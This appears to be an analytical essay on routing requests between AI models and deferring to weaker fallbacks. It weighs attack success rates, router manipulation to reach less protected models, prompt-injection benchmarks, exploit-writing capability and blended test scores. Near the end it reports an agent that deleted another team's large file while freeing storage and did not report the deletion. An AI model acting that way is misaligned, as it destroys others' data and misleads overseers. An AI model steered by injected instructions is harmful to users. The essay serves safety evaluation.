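The most important consequence for a system with several models is arithmetical. Suppose a product has three models, and a certain kind of attack succeeds against them 1%, 3% and 20% of the time. These rates are invented. The router sends 70% of ordinary requests to the first model, 25% to the second and 5% to the third. If attacks reached the models in the same proportions as ordinary requests, they would succeed at an average rate of

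0.70 × 1% + 0.25 × 3% + 0.05 × 20% = 2.45%.

But an attacker who can choose which model answers will choose the third and succeed 20% of the time, about eight times as often. In general, if model i receives share wᵢ of requests and fails at rate fᵢ, the average failure rate is the sum of wᵢfᵢ, but the failure rate on the attacker's requests is the largest fᵢ among the models the attacker can reach.

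The attacker's rate doesn't depend on the shares wᵢ, so using the third model less often doesn't lower it. If that model handled one request in a thousand, an attacker who could reach it would still succeed 20% of the time. Improving the best model doesn't lower the attacker's rate either. Cutting the first model's failure rate from 1% to 0.1% would reduce the average to 1.82% but leave the attacker's rate at 20%. Removing the third model and giving its requests to the second would lower the average to 1.6% and the attacker's rate to 3%. The same reasoning is behind retiring old versions of TLS.

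Attackers rarely have complete control over where a request goes. Suppose an attempt to steer it works only half the time, and otherwise the request goes wherever an ordinary one would. The attack then succeeds 11.2% of the time, still more than four times the average. Repeated attempts widen the gap between models. With ten independent tries, an attacker would succeed at least once 89% of the time against the third model and just under 10% of the time against the first. These figures are rough, because real attempts are not independent and a company may suspend the account long before the tenth.

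Researchers, including Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) in *RerouteGuard*, have reported steering routers towards less protected models. An attacker may not need to do this, because Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin had already found that several routers sent most plainly harmful requests to the weaker model without any interference.

How much router manipulation matters depends on who the attacker is and what they could already do. If a product lets every user pick the weakest model from a menu, a malicious user gains nothing by manipulating the router. Manipulation matters more if the company doesn't otherwise offer the weaker model, or offers it only with extra safeguards. It also matters more when the attacker is a third party. Someone who plants instructions in a web page can't choose a model from the victim's menu, but may be able to influence which model reads the page. Even a successful attack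 may do little damage if the model isn't competent enough to do what the attacker wants.

The average failure rate over ordinary traffic is the right measure of accidental errors, because nobody is choosing the model in order to cause one. A company that publishes a single failure rate for its whole product may therefore describe the risk of accidents accurately but badly understate the risk from attackers.

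### OpenAI's routing of people in distress

The worst-model argument is persuasive only if the models in one product differ in how safely they behave. The best institutional evidence that they can differ is OpenAI's September 2025 plan to move conversations showing acute distress to a reasoning model such as GPT-5-thinking, regardless of which model the person first selected.

According to OpenAI, its reasoning models apply safety guidelines more consistently and spend more time working through the context before they answer. OpenAI trained them with deliberative alignment, which teaches a model safety guidelines and how to reason about them before it replies. In OpenAI's tests, they were also more resistant to adversarial prompts. This finding matters most for the worst-model argument because OpenAI made the models on both sides of the comparison.

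OpenAI began testing the system later that month. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, explained in a statement reposted by the software developer Simon Willison (2025) that the system decides message by message and that any switch away from the default model is temporary. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* reported that some paying users objected, but OpenAI kept the system.

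On 3 October, OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant, its fast default model, after working with more than 170 mental health experts. It then began sending the sensitive parts of conversations to Instant instead. BleepingComputer's *OpenAI confirms GPT-5 is now better at handling mental and emotional distress* quotes an OpenAI support document saying that Instant "now performs just as well as GPT-5 Thinking" on such questions. In a post quoted in The Hans India's *OpenAI Routes Sensitive Chats to GPT-5 Instant for More Supportive Responses*, OpenAI also said the change would get helpful responses to people quickly.

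OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives test results for the default model before and after the update. The scores are the percentage of responses that did not break OpenAI's policies, as judged by other language models:

| Test | 15 August version | 3 October version |
|---|---|---|
| Signs of delusions, psychosis or mania | 27.3% | 92.6% |
| Unhealthy emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 50.7% | 97.6% |
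| Self-harm: intent | 87.4% | 93.3% |
| Self-harm: instructions | 80.5% | 89.0% |

These results don't measure what routing achieved, because they compare two versions of the same default model. The addendum has no scores for GPT-5 Thinking, so outsiders can't use it to check the claim that Instant had caught up. OpenAI built the mental health and emotional reliance tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the August scores are much worse than the model's record in ordinary conversations would be. A separate OpenAI test showed a smaller improvement. According to heise's *ChatGPT*, the new version responded as OpenAI wanted in 91% of 1,000 critical conversations, against 77% for the previous version of GPT-5.

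The episode only partly supports distrust of weaker models. In September, OpenAI judged that its fast model was not the right one to answer someone in acute distress. Within about a month, it was sending those conversations to an updated version of the same model. The update doesn't seem to have made the model more capable in general. Its accuracy on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, went from 46% to 44%. This suggests that the weakness came largely from how OpenAI had trained the model, and that a company can sometimes fix its weakest model instead of sending people to a different one.

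To find the weaknesses it needs to repair, a company that keeps several older models as fallbacks has to test each of them whenever it discovers a new kind of failure. If it tests only the newest model, it may not know which of the models a user can reach is the worst. OpenAI, for example, launched the August version before it had the mental health and emotional reliance tests, and ran them on that version later.

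By late October OpenAI no longer called the destination a reasoning model. It wrote in *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* that it had re-routed sensitive conversations from other models "to safer models". ChatGPT can still switch models automatically for safety, but it is unclear whether the 2025 rule for distress still applies in late 2026. In a 2026 post on sensitive conversations, OpenAI described training ChatGPT to use earlier messages to recognise when an ordinary-looking request may be dangerous. The model should then refuse, try to calm the situation and guide the person towards support.

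### Safeguards that cover every model

Defenders of deferral can reply that a model's own training is only one of its protections. In TLS, the version largely determines how well the connection is protected, so an attacker who forces an old version removes the newer protections. An AI company, however, can put safeguards outside the models, for example by running the same classifier on every model's answers or preventing an agent from sending email outside the company.

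Suppose a shared classifier stops 90% of the attacks that get past any of the three invented models. The attacker's success rate against the worst model falls from 20% to 2%, below the 3% rate for the middle model without the classifier. Attacks on the worst model still succeed twenty times as often as attacks on the best one, whose rate falls to 0.1%. But the company may reasonably decide that 2% is low enough, depending on how much harm a successful attack does.

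This reply works only if the safeguard covers every model. Companies sometimes give weaker models fewer checks on purpose, as OpenAI does with GPT-5.6 Luna. That can be sensible, but nobody can then cite the missing checks as protection for the weaker model.

The safeguard must also catch the attacks that work on the weaker model. If 20% of attacks work on the weakest model, a classifier that stops 90% of attacks overall might stop only half of those, perhaps because the same disguise works on both. The attacker's success rate would then be 10%, not 2%. A company therefore needs to test the classifier together with each model, using the attacks that succeed against that model. A hard limit on what an agent can do avoids this problem, because an agent with no means of emailing strangers can't email them, whichever model an attack works on.

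Shared safeguards are much less useful when the harm comes from a poor answer rather than a forbidden one. A classifier could block a reply that encourages someone's delusion, but it can't write a better one, so a person in crisis may get only a standard message. To help that person, OpenAI needed a model that could answer well.

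## Working out whether a deferral lowers harm

Whether a particular deferral lowers harm depends on who sent the deferred requests and how each model would have answered them. The calculation is short, but some of its inputs are hard to measure.

### Counting only the deferred requests

Suppose a system defers a share d of its requests. The strong model answers the others exactly as it would have done anyway, so they make no difference to the result. The change in average harm is therefore

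change in harm per request = d × (W − S).

Deferral lowers harm whenever W, the average harm the weaker model causes on the deferred requests, is below S, the average harm the strong model would have caused on them. Bhatti and Vaddina base their study of safety routers on this comparison, which they acknowledge is not new.

Both averages cover only the deferred requests, and averaging over ordinary traffic can give the opposite answer. In an invented example, a product receives 10,000 requests, 30 of them malicious. Its trigger flags 200 requests, 20 malicious and 180 false positives. The table shows the chance that each model complies with a malicious request, or makes a harmful mistake on a harmless one, multiplied by the average resulting harm in arbitrary units.

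| Expected harm per request | Strong model | Weaker model |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious request | 5% × 100 = 5 | 8% × 10 = 0.8 |
| Harmless request | 0.2% × 20 = 0.04 | 0.5% × 20 = 0.1 |

Deferring the 20 malicious requests reduces harm by 4.2 units each, or 84 in total. Deferring the 180 harmless ones adds 0.06 units each, or 10.8 in total, so the net reduction is 73.2 units. In the identity, d is 2% and W − S is −0.366, so harm falls by about 0.0073 units for each of the 10,000 requests.

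If the weaker model answered all 10,000 requests, total harm would rise from about 549 units to 1,021, because its extra mistakes on harmless requests would outweigh the harm it prevents on others. A company that compared the two models only on ordinary traffic would find the weaker one nearly twice as harmful, and might reject a fallback that lowers harm.

The deferral breaks even when the saving on malicious requests equals the extra harm on harmless ones. If p is the malicious share of the flagged requests, that happens when

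4.2p = 0.06(1 − p),

which gives a p of about 1.4%, or one malicious request in 71. The trigger in the example is comfortably above that, at 10%. But the break-even point is sensitive to the weaker model's mistakes. If it made harmful mistakes on 2% of harmless requests instead of 0.5%, the trigger would need to be right about 8% of the time.

A company can't observe S in normal use, because the strong model never answers the deferred requests. It can estimate S by privately running both models on a sample of flagged requests and grading the answers. The calculation also assumes that deferral doesn't change what users do next. If an attacker keeps rewriting a deferred request until the strong model answers it, the harm from that answer offsets some of the reduction in harm from deferring.

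### Willingness and competence

For misuse, the expected harm from a model's answer is the product of three terms:

P(the model complies) × P(its help works, given that it complies) × the damage if the help works.

The first term measures willingness, the second competence and the third severity. Suppose a successful attack in the invented example does 200 units of damage. The strong model complies with 5% of malicious requests, and its help works half the time. The weaker model complies with 8%, but its help works only one time in twenty. The expected harm is then

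strong model: 0.05 × 0.5 × 200 = 5

weaker model: 0.08 × 0.05 × 200 = 0.8.

The weaker model is easier to persuade to help with malicious requests, but its help is a tenth as likely to succeed. It would have to comply with half of all malicious requests to do as much harm as the strong model.

Suppose the harm takes almost no skill, such as emailing a private file to a stranger. Both models succeed whenever they comply, so the weaker model, which complies 8% of the time compared with 5% for the strong one, does 60% more harm. Deferral therefore increases harm in this case, even though the same compliance rates support it when the harm is building an exploit. Much of the disagreement between the two camps comes from thinking about different harms.

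A model's refusal rate measures only its willingness to help. A company that chose its fallback by refusal rate would keep the strong model in both cases, which would be the wrong choice for the exploit. Because a test of dangerous ability doesn't measure how often the model would agree to help, the company needs both results for the same kind of request. It should also measure competence on the requests the model complies with, since a model may refuse the most explicit requests and help mainly with vague ones, where its help is less useful.

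### A rule for each request

Machine-learning researchers study a similar decision under the name learning to defer. A model either answers a case itself or passes it to an "expert", which can be a person or another model. Loss measures how bad an answer is. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) gives the basic rule, which it credits to work by Chow in 1970, that the system should defer if the model's expected loss on the case exceeds the expert's by more than a threshold. A higher threshold makes the system defer less often. Without the expert's loss, the problem becomes deciding when to give no answer. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, developed a way to train the model and the deferral decision together, so that the ideal result agrees with the best possible rule.

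The rule allows deferral to a weaker model wherever that model's expected loss is lower, even though the second model is called the "expert". For safety, researchers have to define loss as harm, including its severity. If loss only means a wrong answer, a correct recipe for a nerve agent has no loss, and the rule would send the request to whichever model was more likely to get the chemistry right.

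Applying the rule to individual requests also shows how wide a trigger should be. Suppose the company in the example widens its trigger to catch another 1,000 requests, five of them malicious. The extra deferrals reduce harm by 21 units on the malicious requests and increase it by about 60 on the harmless ones. The wider trigger still reduces harm by 34.5 units overall, so it would pass a test of the whole system, but the narrow trigger reduced harm by 73.2. A company should therefore separately check each batch of requests it adds, because the system can still reduce harm overall when the added deferrals increase it.

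The right decision can also change over time. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) extends the rule to experts whose reliability varies. The system defers when the expert's current chance of being right is at least as high as the model's own. A fallback model's reliability can change even if the company never updates it. If someone publishes an attack that works on the fallback, W rises immediately, but S may stay the same. A company that measured W only once, at launch, would keep deferring requests that it should now refuse or send to another model.

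### The comparison with refusal

Refusing all 200 flagged requests in the example would prevent all 107.2 units of harm that the strong model would have caused, 34 more than deferral would. However, any comparison of the two must also include the help that harmless users would lose if their requests were refused.

Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, propose a way to count usefulness and damage separately. Correct answers add to a system's usefulness. A wrong answer adds nothing to usefulness, and any damage it does is counted separately. The calculation can therefore include both the help the user didn't get and the damage from the same wrong answer without counting any loss twice.

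In the example, suppose the strong model's answer to a harmless request is worth one unit of usefulness on average and the weaker model's is worth 0.8. Deferral then loses 36 units of usefulness and refusal loses 180. Let λ be the amount of harm the company would accept to preserve one unit of usefulness. The total cost of each option is

strong model answers: 107.2

weaker model answers: 34 + 36λ

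refusal: 180λ.

Deferral is the best option when λ is between about 0.24 and 2.03. The company should refuse below that range and let the strong model answer above it. People will disagree about λ, and Abbas and colleagues recommend reporting results over a range of values when there is no agreed value.

They also warn against dividing usefulness by cost, because the ratio can favour a system that does hardly anything. They compare a system that correctly completes 20% of requests at one cent per request with another that completes 90% at ten cents per request. If a correct answer is worth a dollar, the first system's ratio is more than twice the second's, but the second produces over four times as much net value. A safety score that divides useful answers by harm would have the same bias towards systems that refuse nearly everything.

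Some harms should have their own limits instead of being added to a total. Abbas and colleagues set a maximum probability for each severe kind of failure, such as a serious clinical error, and compare only the systems that stay within those limits. This can rule out a deferral that seems to lower total harm. In the example, a malicious request leads to a successful attack 2.5% of the time with the strong model and 0.4% with the weaker one. If the company's limit for that attack were 0.1%, both models would be unacceptable, however many students the weaker one helped.

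### A router against a single fixed model

So far, the alternative to deferral has been to let the strong model answer or to refuse. A company could also use its safest model for everything. Bhatti and Vaddina studied whether choosing a model for each request does better than that. They use "deferral" for any switch away from the best single model, whether to a stronger or weaker one, so their results are about switching in general.

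Bhatti and Vaddina took their main data from HELM Safety, a public collection of test results in which 44 models had responded to 393 requests for harmful output in seven categories. They counted a response as harmful if either of two automated judges had graded it as harmful. For agents, they used AgentDojo, which tests whether planted instructions can redirect an agent. It let them compare 28 configurations, each a model with or without extra defences, on 478 scenarios.

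Their router used the words in a request to predict how likely each model was to respond harmfully, then chose the model with the lowest predicted risk. One setting controlled how much weight the router gave to the request versus each model's average record. At one extreme, the router ignored the request and always chose the same model. The researchers tuned this setting on training data.

The router was compared with two fixed models. The honest baseline was the model that did the least harm on the training requests, which a company could choose in practice. The hindsight baseline was the model that did the least harm on the test requests. Nobody could pick that model in advance, but at least one major routing benchmark uses this kind of comparison. Choosing with hindsight can only make the fixed model look better, and so the router look worse.

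The results also depended on how the researchers split the data. A random split puts requests from the same categories in both the training and test sets. When the researchers instead held out whole categories, the router received kinds of requests it had never seen in training, as a safety system does when attackers try something new. The table shows the share of harmful responses on held-out categories. The first three rows average over many small groups of models drawn from the 44.

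| Models to choose from | Hindsight baseline | Honest baseline | Tuned router |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18.7% | 23.0% | 22.3% |
| 3 | 12.8% | 19.5% | 18.1% |
| 5 | 6.5% | 16.2% | 13.9% |
| 44 | 0.0% | 11.3% | 8.2% |

The router did worse than the hindsight baseline at every size. It did better than the honest baseline on average, but the two tied in the median case. With random splits, however, hindsight added only 0.3 to 3 percentage points, and the router did better than both baselines. On AgentDojo, with two to five configurations to choose from, hindsight's advantage rose from 0.3 or 0.4 points with random splits to nearly three points when the researchers held out whole groups of tasks.

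The router's small lead on unfamiliar categories came almost entirely from choosing a different single model. It used both models in only 0.5% of two-model groups and never used more than one in larger groups. It usually chose the same model as the honest baseline, and in those cases it deferred no requests and harm did not change. With random splits, the router used more than one model in 59% to 100% of the groups.

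Bhatti and Vaddina also found that the router's switches away from the honest baseline raised harm more on requests that were dangerous for most models. They divided the HELM requests into four bands by how often models responded harmfully. On the requests where the router switched, harm rose by less than one percentage point in the safest band and by 33 points in the riskiest. Part of that gap comes from the measurement itself, because two models' rates of harm can differ more when harmful responses are common. But the pattern remained when the researchers divided each increase by the band's average rate of harm.

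For agents, even a perfect router that chose a configuration before the agent started work could reduce harm by no more than two points. One configuration already had a harm rate of only 0.2%, so always choosing it was hard to improve on.

### What the study can support

The results are a good reason to test a deferral system on kinds of request its trigger was not trained on, and to compare the system with a fixed model chosen beforehand. A trigger that does well on its training categories may have learned to recognise just those categories, which is useful only while attackers keep to them.

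The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. Of the seven sets of safety tests examined, only HELM's main set showed a large effect, and only three passed the statistical test that the researchers had fixed in advance. The measured effect also depends on the judge. With all 44 models available, the gain from hindsight was 11.3 points when a response counted as harmful if either judge labelled it so, but 1.2 points under one judge alone and 9.2 under the other. The chat tests are in English and are mostly single exchanges. The AgentDojo comparison covers only one family of attacks, and none of the agent data naturally contains several models with complementary weaknesses, the case in which choosing between models should help most.

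The study's most important limit on the question of deferring to a weaker model is that it records only whether each response is harmful, not how much damage a harmful response would do. It therefore largely leaves out the competence and severity terms, which the case for a weaker fallback depends on. The study is evidence against expecting a router to identify which model is most likely to refuse each new kind of request. It provides much less evidence about a company that sends every virology question to a model it already knows is worse at virology.

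A lower harm rate can also come with a loss of usefulness that the rate doesn't measure. The least harmful of the 44 models refused harmless requests 1.62 times as often as the median model. A company that used it for everything would lower harm partly by turning away people with harmless requests.

### How much depends on the fallback

Bhatti and Vaddina also used records of past agent runs to estimate what would happen if a system handed a task to a fallback whenever the first model gave no sign of noticing planted instructions. Interference that made one model less likely to notice them lowered estimated harm by 4.9 to 10.6 percentage points when the possible fallbacks included one resistant model. Without that resistant model, the same interference raised estimated harm by 2.3 to 8.9 points.

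The identity explains how the same interference could have opposite effects. Most of the first models almost never showed signs of noticing, so the system handed over 94% to 98% of tasks. With d that close to 100%, total harm depends almost entirely on W, the harm from the fallback. A developer who measured only how often the first model noticed an attack would learn very little about the whole system's safety.

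These figures are estimates, because nobody ran the complete system. They assume the system can detect, before the first model does anything harmful, whether that model noticed the instructions. They also assume the fallback starts the task from the beginning, which avoids the problems of taking over half-finished work.

### Test scores that mix two models

Estimating W and S requires knowing which model wrote each answer. This was difficult with Claude Fable 5. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, Anthropic's coding tool recorded a switch to Opus 4.8 in a separate log entry rather than in the answer, so testers had to search the logs.

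A test score that includes fallback answers is a weighted average:

blended score = (1 − d) × the strong model's score on the tasks it kept + d × the weaker model's score on the tasks it received.

Testers disagreed about whether to use this average. Artificial Analysis (2026) counted the fallback answers and gave Fable 5 a score of 64.9 on its index of ten tests, the highest of any model at the time. Vals AI, another testing company, reported results both with the fallback answers counted and with them scored as failures, which is equivalent to giving the weaker model a score of zero. The table shows some of Vals AI's results for Fable 5, as reported in *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, and for the later Fable 5.1, from Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026).

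| Test | Model | Fallback answers counted | Fallback answers scored as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vals Index | Fable 5 | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| GPQA Diamond | Fable 5 | 93.2% | 55.6% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Fable 5.1 | 85.0% | 79.0% |
| SRE Bench | Fable 5.1 | 22.9% | 10.7% |

GPQA Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions, many of which a biology or chemistry classifier would flag as dangerous. Fable 5 ranked second on it with the fallback to Opus 4.8 and 94th without. The difference between the two scores implies that Opus 4.8 supplied the right answer to about 38% of the questions. The fallback hardly changed the overall index, because most of the index's tasks don't involve the flagged subjects. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) lists only four tests on which the fallback had much effect.

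The share of deferred work also depends on what the tester counts. Anthropic's launch figure for Fable 5, under 5%, is a share of sessions. Artificial Analysis found the fallback in about 8% of tasks across its index, with 9% in Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very difficult academic questions, and only 2% in its tests of professional work. For Fable 5.1, it reported that fallback models wrote about 4% of the output tokens, which isn't directly comparable with the 8% for Fable 5 because that figure is a share of tasks.

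Results like these can be misleading about the capability gap, because the trigger doesn't select tasks at random. On SRE Bench, a fallback model took part in 195 of the 262 tasks. The two scores in the table imply that Fable 5.1 passed 28 of the 67 tasks it completed alone (42%), while the system passed 32 of the 195 that involved a fallback (16%). The flagged tasks may have been harder, in which case Fable would have done worse on them too.

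Agents' Last Exam shows the opposite selection effect. Fable 5's pass rate on the tasks it did itself was about five points higher than Opus 4.8's on the tasks diverted to Opus. When Opus attempted the tasks Fable had done itself, it passed only 15.8%, seven points less than Fable. The diverted tasks may have been easier, or Opus may have benefited from Fable's work before the switch.

The testers also reported that Fable's safeguards affected about 35% of the tasks in that exam. This is more than double the earlier estimate from the pass rates, so the testers may have weighted or grouped the tasks differently. If 35% is right, refusing those tasks would have reduced the overall pass rate to about 15%, so the fallback preserved even more of the system's usefulness than the earlier estimate suggested.

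A blended score can also change while the model's name stays the same. When Anthropic brought Fable 5 back with a new cybersecurity classifier, its score on APEX-SWE, a software engineering test, fell by about ten points to 54.8%. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* attributes the drop to the extra fallbacks. Nearly all of the loss came from tasks on diagnosing faults in running software, where the score fell from 69.7% to 50.3%. The score was almost unchanged on Mercor's tests of professional services work.

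Better records solve part of this problem. Inspect, the testing software of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), records which model produced each answer and counts the fallbacks in each task. UK AISI's *Fallbacks* warns that a refusal normally scores zero and looks the same as a genuine failure, so Inspect has an option to report refusals as errors instead. However, when a fallback model answers, Anthropic's interface doesn't report which kind of danger the classifier detected. A tester therefore can't easily separate biology deferrals from cybersecurity ones, although the capability gap may be quite different in each.

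The blended score suits a customer who wants to know how well the product works. To calculate how a deferral affects harm, a tester needs to know how the strong model would have responded to the requests that the trigger diverted. Outside testers could not find this out for Fable 5, because they had no access to the model without its classifiers.

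## What changes when the model is less capable

Anthropic and OpenAI can test their own models with the safeguards switched off, and they publish some of the results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. Outsiders can use these reports to compare several real pairs of a model and its weaker fallback. The weaker model is usually much worse at building cyberattacks, but it is also often easier to redirect with hidden instructions. Cheating and damaging mistakes don't consistently rise or fall with capability.

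Most of the figures for Anthropic's models come from its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, which usually gives results for Mythos 5 rather than Fable 5. Mythos 5 is Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, so its results are a reasonable substitute. On a test of long conversations about elections, one of the few for which Anthropic reports both, Mythos 5 responded appropriately 93% of the time and Fable 5 88%, with overlapping margins of error.

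### Cyberattacks

When a Fable user asks for help building an exploit, Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic used several tests to measure how much worse Opus 4.8 is than Fable at this. In one, it gave each model a set of known crashes in an old version of Firefox and asked it to turn one into a working exploit, 250 times in all. In ExploitBench, the model has to do the same with 41 flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. OSS-Fuzz is harder, because the model has to find an unknown flaw in up-to-date software before it can exploit it. CyScenarioBench, from the security company Irregular, tests whether a model can plan and carry out an attack with many dependent stages on a simulated network.

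| Test | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox: attempts that produced a working exploit | 88.4% | 52.4% | 8.8% |
| ExploitBench: complete exploits | 132 | 99 | 2 |
| OSS-Fuzz: targets where the model found a flaw | 80% | 79.4% | 38.5% |
| OSS-Fuzz: complete exploits | 13 | 4 | 0 |
| CyScenarioBench: challenges completed | 47.0% | 33.7% | 24.4% |

The capability gap between Fable and its fallback, Opus 4.8, depends heavily on the task. If both models comply equally often and a successful attack does equal damage, the Firefox results imply that deferring to Opus 4.8 removes 90% of the harm from exploit writing, but the CyScenarioBench results imply only 48% for coordinating a multi-stage attack. If a fallback is half as bad for a harmless user as a refusal, it must remove more than half of the harm to justify a wider trigger. Opus 4.8 does so for exploit writing but falls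 just short for multi-stage attacks.

The results also support Anthropic's decision not to use Opus 5 as the cybersecurity fallback. Opus 5 built a working Firefox exploit in over half its attempts. Anthropic also reports that UK AISI judged an early version of Opus 5 about as capable as Mythos 5 of attacking small, weakly defended company networks once inside. AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders, so real attacks would be harder.

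Nearly all of the protection from deferring to a weaker model comes from its lack of skill. On 61 malicious coding requests, each repeated ten times, Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 refused at nearly the same rate (90.3% and 89.4%).

The most direct evidence available comes from Anthropic's test of the whole system with its fallback switched on. In this automated audit, one AI model put another into simulated situations, some with a malicious user, and a third scored the behaviour. Opus 5 with its safeguards, including the fallback to Opus 4.8, scored slightly worse than Opus 5 alone on several measures, including willingness to help with cyberattacks. Anthropic still believes the full system is safer than Opus 5 alone, because Opus 4.8 is less capable and its help is less useful to attackers, and it points out that these scores largely measure willingness. The exploit tests make Anthropic's view reasonable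 for exploits, but the audit did not measure the damage itself.

### A smaller gap at OpenAI

Less evidence supported OpenAI's first cybersecurity fallback, from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.2. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports results on Cyber Range, a set of 15 scenarios in which a model attacks a simulated network. A model passes a scenario if it succeeds at least once in 16 attempts. GPT-5.3-Codex passed 80% of the scenarios, and GPT-5.2 Thinking, the general-purpose version of GPT-5.2, passed 47%.

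That comparison exaggerates the gap. The card gives no result for GPT-5.2 Thinking on four of the scenarios, and the 47% includes them as failures. On the 11 scenarios with results for both models, GPT-5.3-Codex passed ten and GPT-5.2 Thinking passed seven.

Irregular ran its own tests and found no advantage for the newer model over GPT-5.2 Thinking:

| Irregular's tests, average success rate | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
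|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on simulated networks | 86% | 68% | 100% |
| Finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | 72% | 75% | 80% |
| Avoiding detection | 53% | 52% | 53% |

Irregular ran GPT-5.3-Codex in different software from the comparison models, so these figures can't rank the models precisely, but they still weaken the case for the fallback. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had reached its High threshold, but applied the extra safeguards as a precaution. GPT-5.2 Thinking followed OpenAI's cybersecurity policy slightly more consistently in tests, which was one other reason to prefer it.

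The Cyber Range results also show why a model's general ranking is a poor guide to its danger. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an older model specialised for coding, passed nine of the 11 shared scenarios, while the newer and more general GPT-5.2 Thinking passed seven. That difference could be luck, but a company that picked the older model as its fallback just because of its age could have made the system more dangerous.

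### Biology

Fable's flagged biology requests go to Opus 5, which performs about as well as Mythos 5 on short tests. On virology questions that include images, Opus 5 scored 0.59, Mythos 5 scored 0.56, and human experts averaged 0.22. Opus 4.8, the previous biology fallback, scored 0.47. In a two-hour task of predicting and designing RNA sequences, Opus 5 matched Mythos 5 on design and had a higher median score on prediction.

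Mythos 5 did better than Opus 5 on longer tasks. With a 24-hour limit and a set of graded earlier attempts to improve on, it scored slightly higher on every RNA measure except one. Anthropic also asked both models to plan and run a 24-hour protein-design project with a $10,000 budget. The goal was to design 30 proteins that would attach to one muscle-regulating protein but not to a nearly identical one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30, ranked and checked. One run of Opus 5 delivered 17 unranked designs after giving up on telling the two similar proteins apart, and another delivered nothing. Anthropic attributes both failures to Opus 5 getting stuck repeatedly checking its own work.

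One run of Mythos 5 and two runs of an early version of Opus 5 are thin evidence for an important decision, and Anthropic acknowledges that it has not done the experiment at scale. Getting stuck in checks is also a different weakness from not knowing enough biology. A later update might fix the first, and it would matter less if a person were directing the work. The biology fallback probably removes much of the danger from projects that the model runs alone, but far less from a person who asks it for expert help.

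### Misuse that takes little skill

The gap nearly disappears for some other kinds of misuse. Anthropic tested whether its models could run a social media influence campaign over several simulated weeks, using versions with less training to refuse harmful requests so that the test would measure ability. In a campaign to discourage people from voting, Mythos 5 had a median score of 24 out of 32 and Opus 4.8 scored 21. In a campaign to inflame social divisions, Opus 4.8 scored 24 and Mythos 5 scored 23.5. The normal versions of these models refused both tasks. Without those refusals, switching to Opus 4.8 would provide very little protection.

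Another of Anthropic's tests measures willingness by giving a model control of a computer and asking it to do 112 harmful tasks, such as collecting data on people without permission. Mythos 5 failed to refuse 14.3% of the time, Opus 4.8 18.3% and Opus 5 6.3%. If all three are equally competent at these tasks, deferring from Mythos 5 to Opus 4.8 would raise harm by 28%, and deferring to Opus 5 would cut it by more than half. Fable's classifiers mainly target other kinds of request, so these figures matter most to a company considering extending its triggers to everyday fraud and surveillance.

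### Hidden instructions

The security company Gray Swan built a benchmark for indirect prompt injection with UK AISI, its American counterpart and several AI developers. Its 28 scenarios test whether hidden instructions can make an agent do something harmful and irreversible, such as leaking private data or sending money. The benchmark uses 1,130 attacks that had worked well across different models.

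Anthropic reports that an attacker given 15 attempts succeeds at least once 2.6% of the time against Mythos 5, 2.0% against Opus 5 and 5.5% against Opus 4.8. Fable's biology fallback, Opus 5, is therefore slightly harder to redirect than Fable itself, while attacks on its cybersecurity fallback, Opus 4.8, are about twice as likely to succeed.

The gap is larger in absolute terms for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models. The rate was 20.0% for Sol (the most capable), 30.4% for Terra and 43.9% for Luna. OpenAI offers Luna to users when an extra safety check delays their request. Anthropic tested its own models without additional safeguards and its competitors' models through their public services, which may have had some. That makes comparisons between companies uncertain but affects the comparison between Sol and Luna less.

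Anthropic also ran tests in which the attacker adapts to the models. These give the percentage of individual attempts that succeeded, without additional safeguards and with the models reasoning before they act:

| Setting | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 0.45% | 0.56% | 7.03% | 0.31% |
| Controlling a computer | 0.82% | 0.54% | 7.14% | 2.25% |
| Browsing the web | 29.7% | 3.70% | 31.5% | 0.93% |

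When ordinary coding work triggers Fable's cybersecurity classifier, the switch to Opus 4.8 makes an attack hidden in the material the model reads about 16 times as likely to work. Most of the users affected are probably harmless, so a measure meant to stop malicious users exposes innocent ones to attacks by third parties. In a browser, however, the same switch makes almost no difference, because Mythos 5 is nearly as easy to redirect as Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 is the most resistant model in both settings, although it is cheaper and generally less capable than the other three.

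Giving weaker and stronger models the same safeguards can remove most of the difference in how often attacks succeed. When Anthropic added its strongest protections for web browsing, which check both what the model reads and what it tries to do, no attack succeeded against Mythos 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5, and 0.08% of attempts succeeded against Opus 4.8.

A lighter safeguard, which only inspects incoming material, protected the two models less evenly. When the models controlled a computer, it stopped 44% of the attacks that would have worked on Mythos 5 and 28% of those that would have worked on Opus 4.8. In coding, it stopped 9% of such attacks on Mythos 5 and 70% on Opus 4.8.

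### Cheating and sabotage

A model cheats when it completes a task in a way that defeats the task's purpose. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, measures how often agents do this in ordinary work. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test as 25 scenarios across 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

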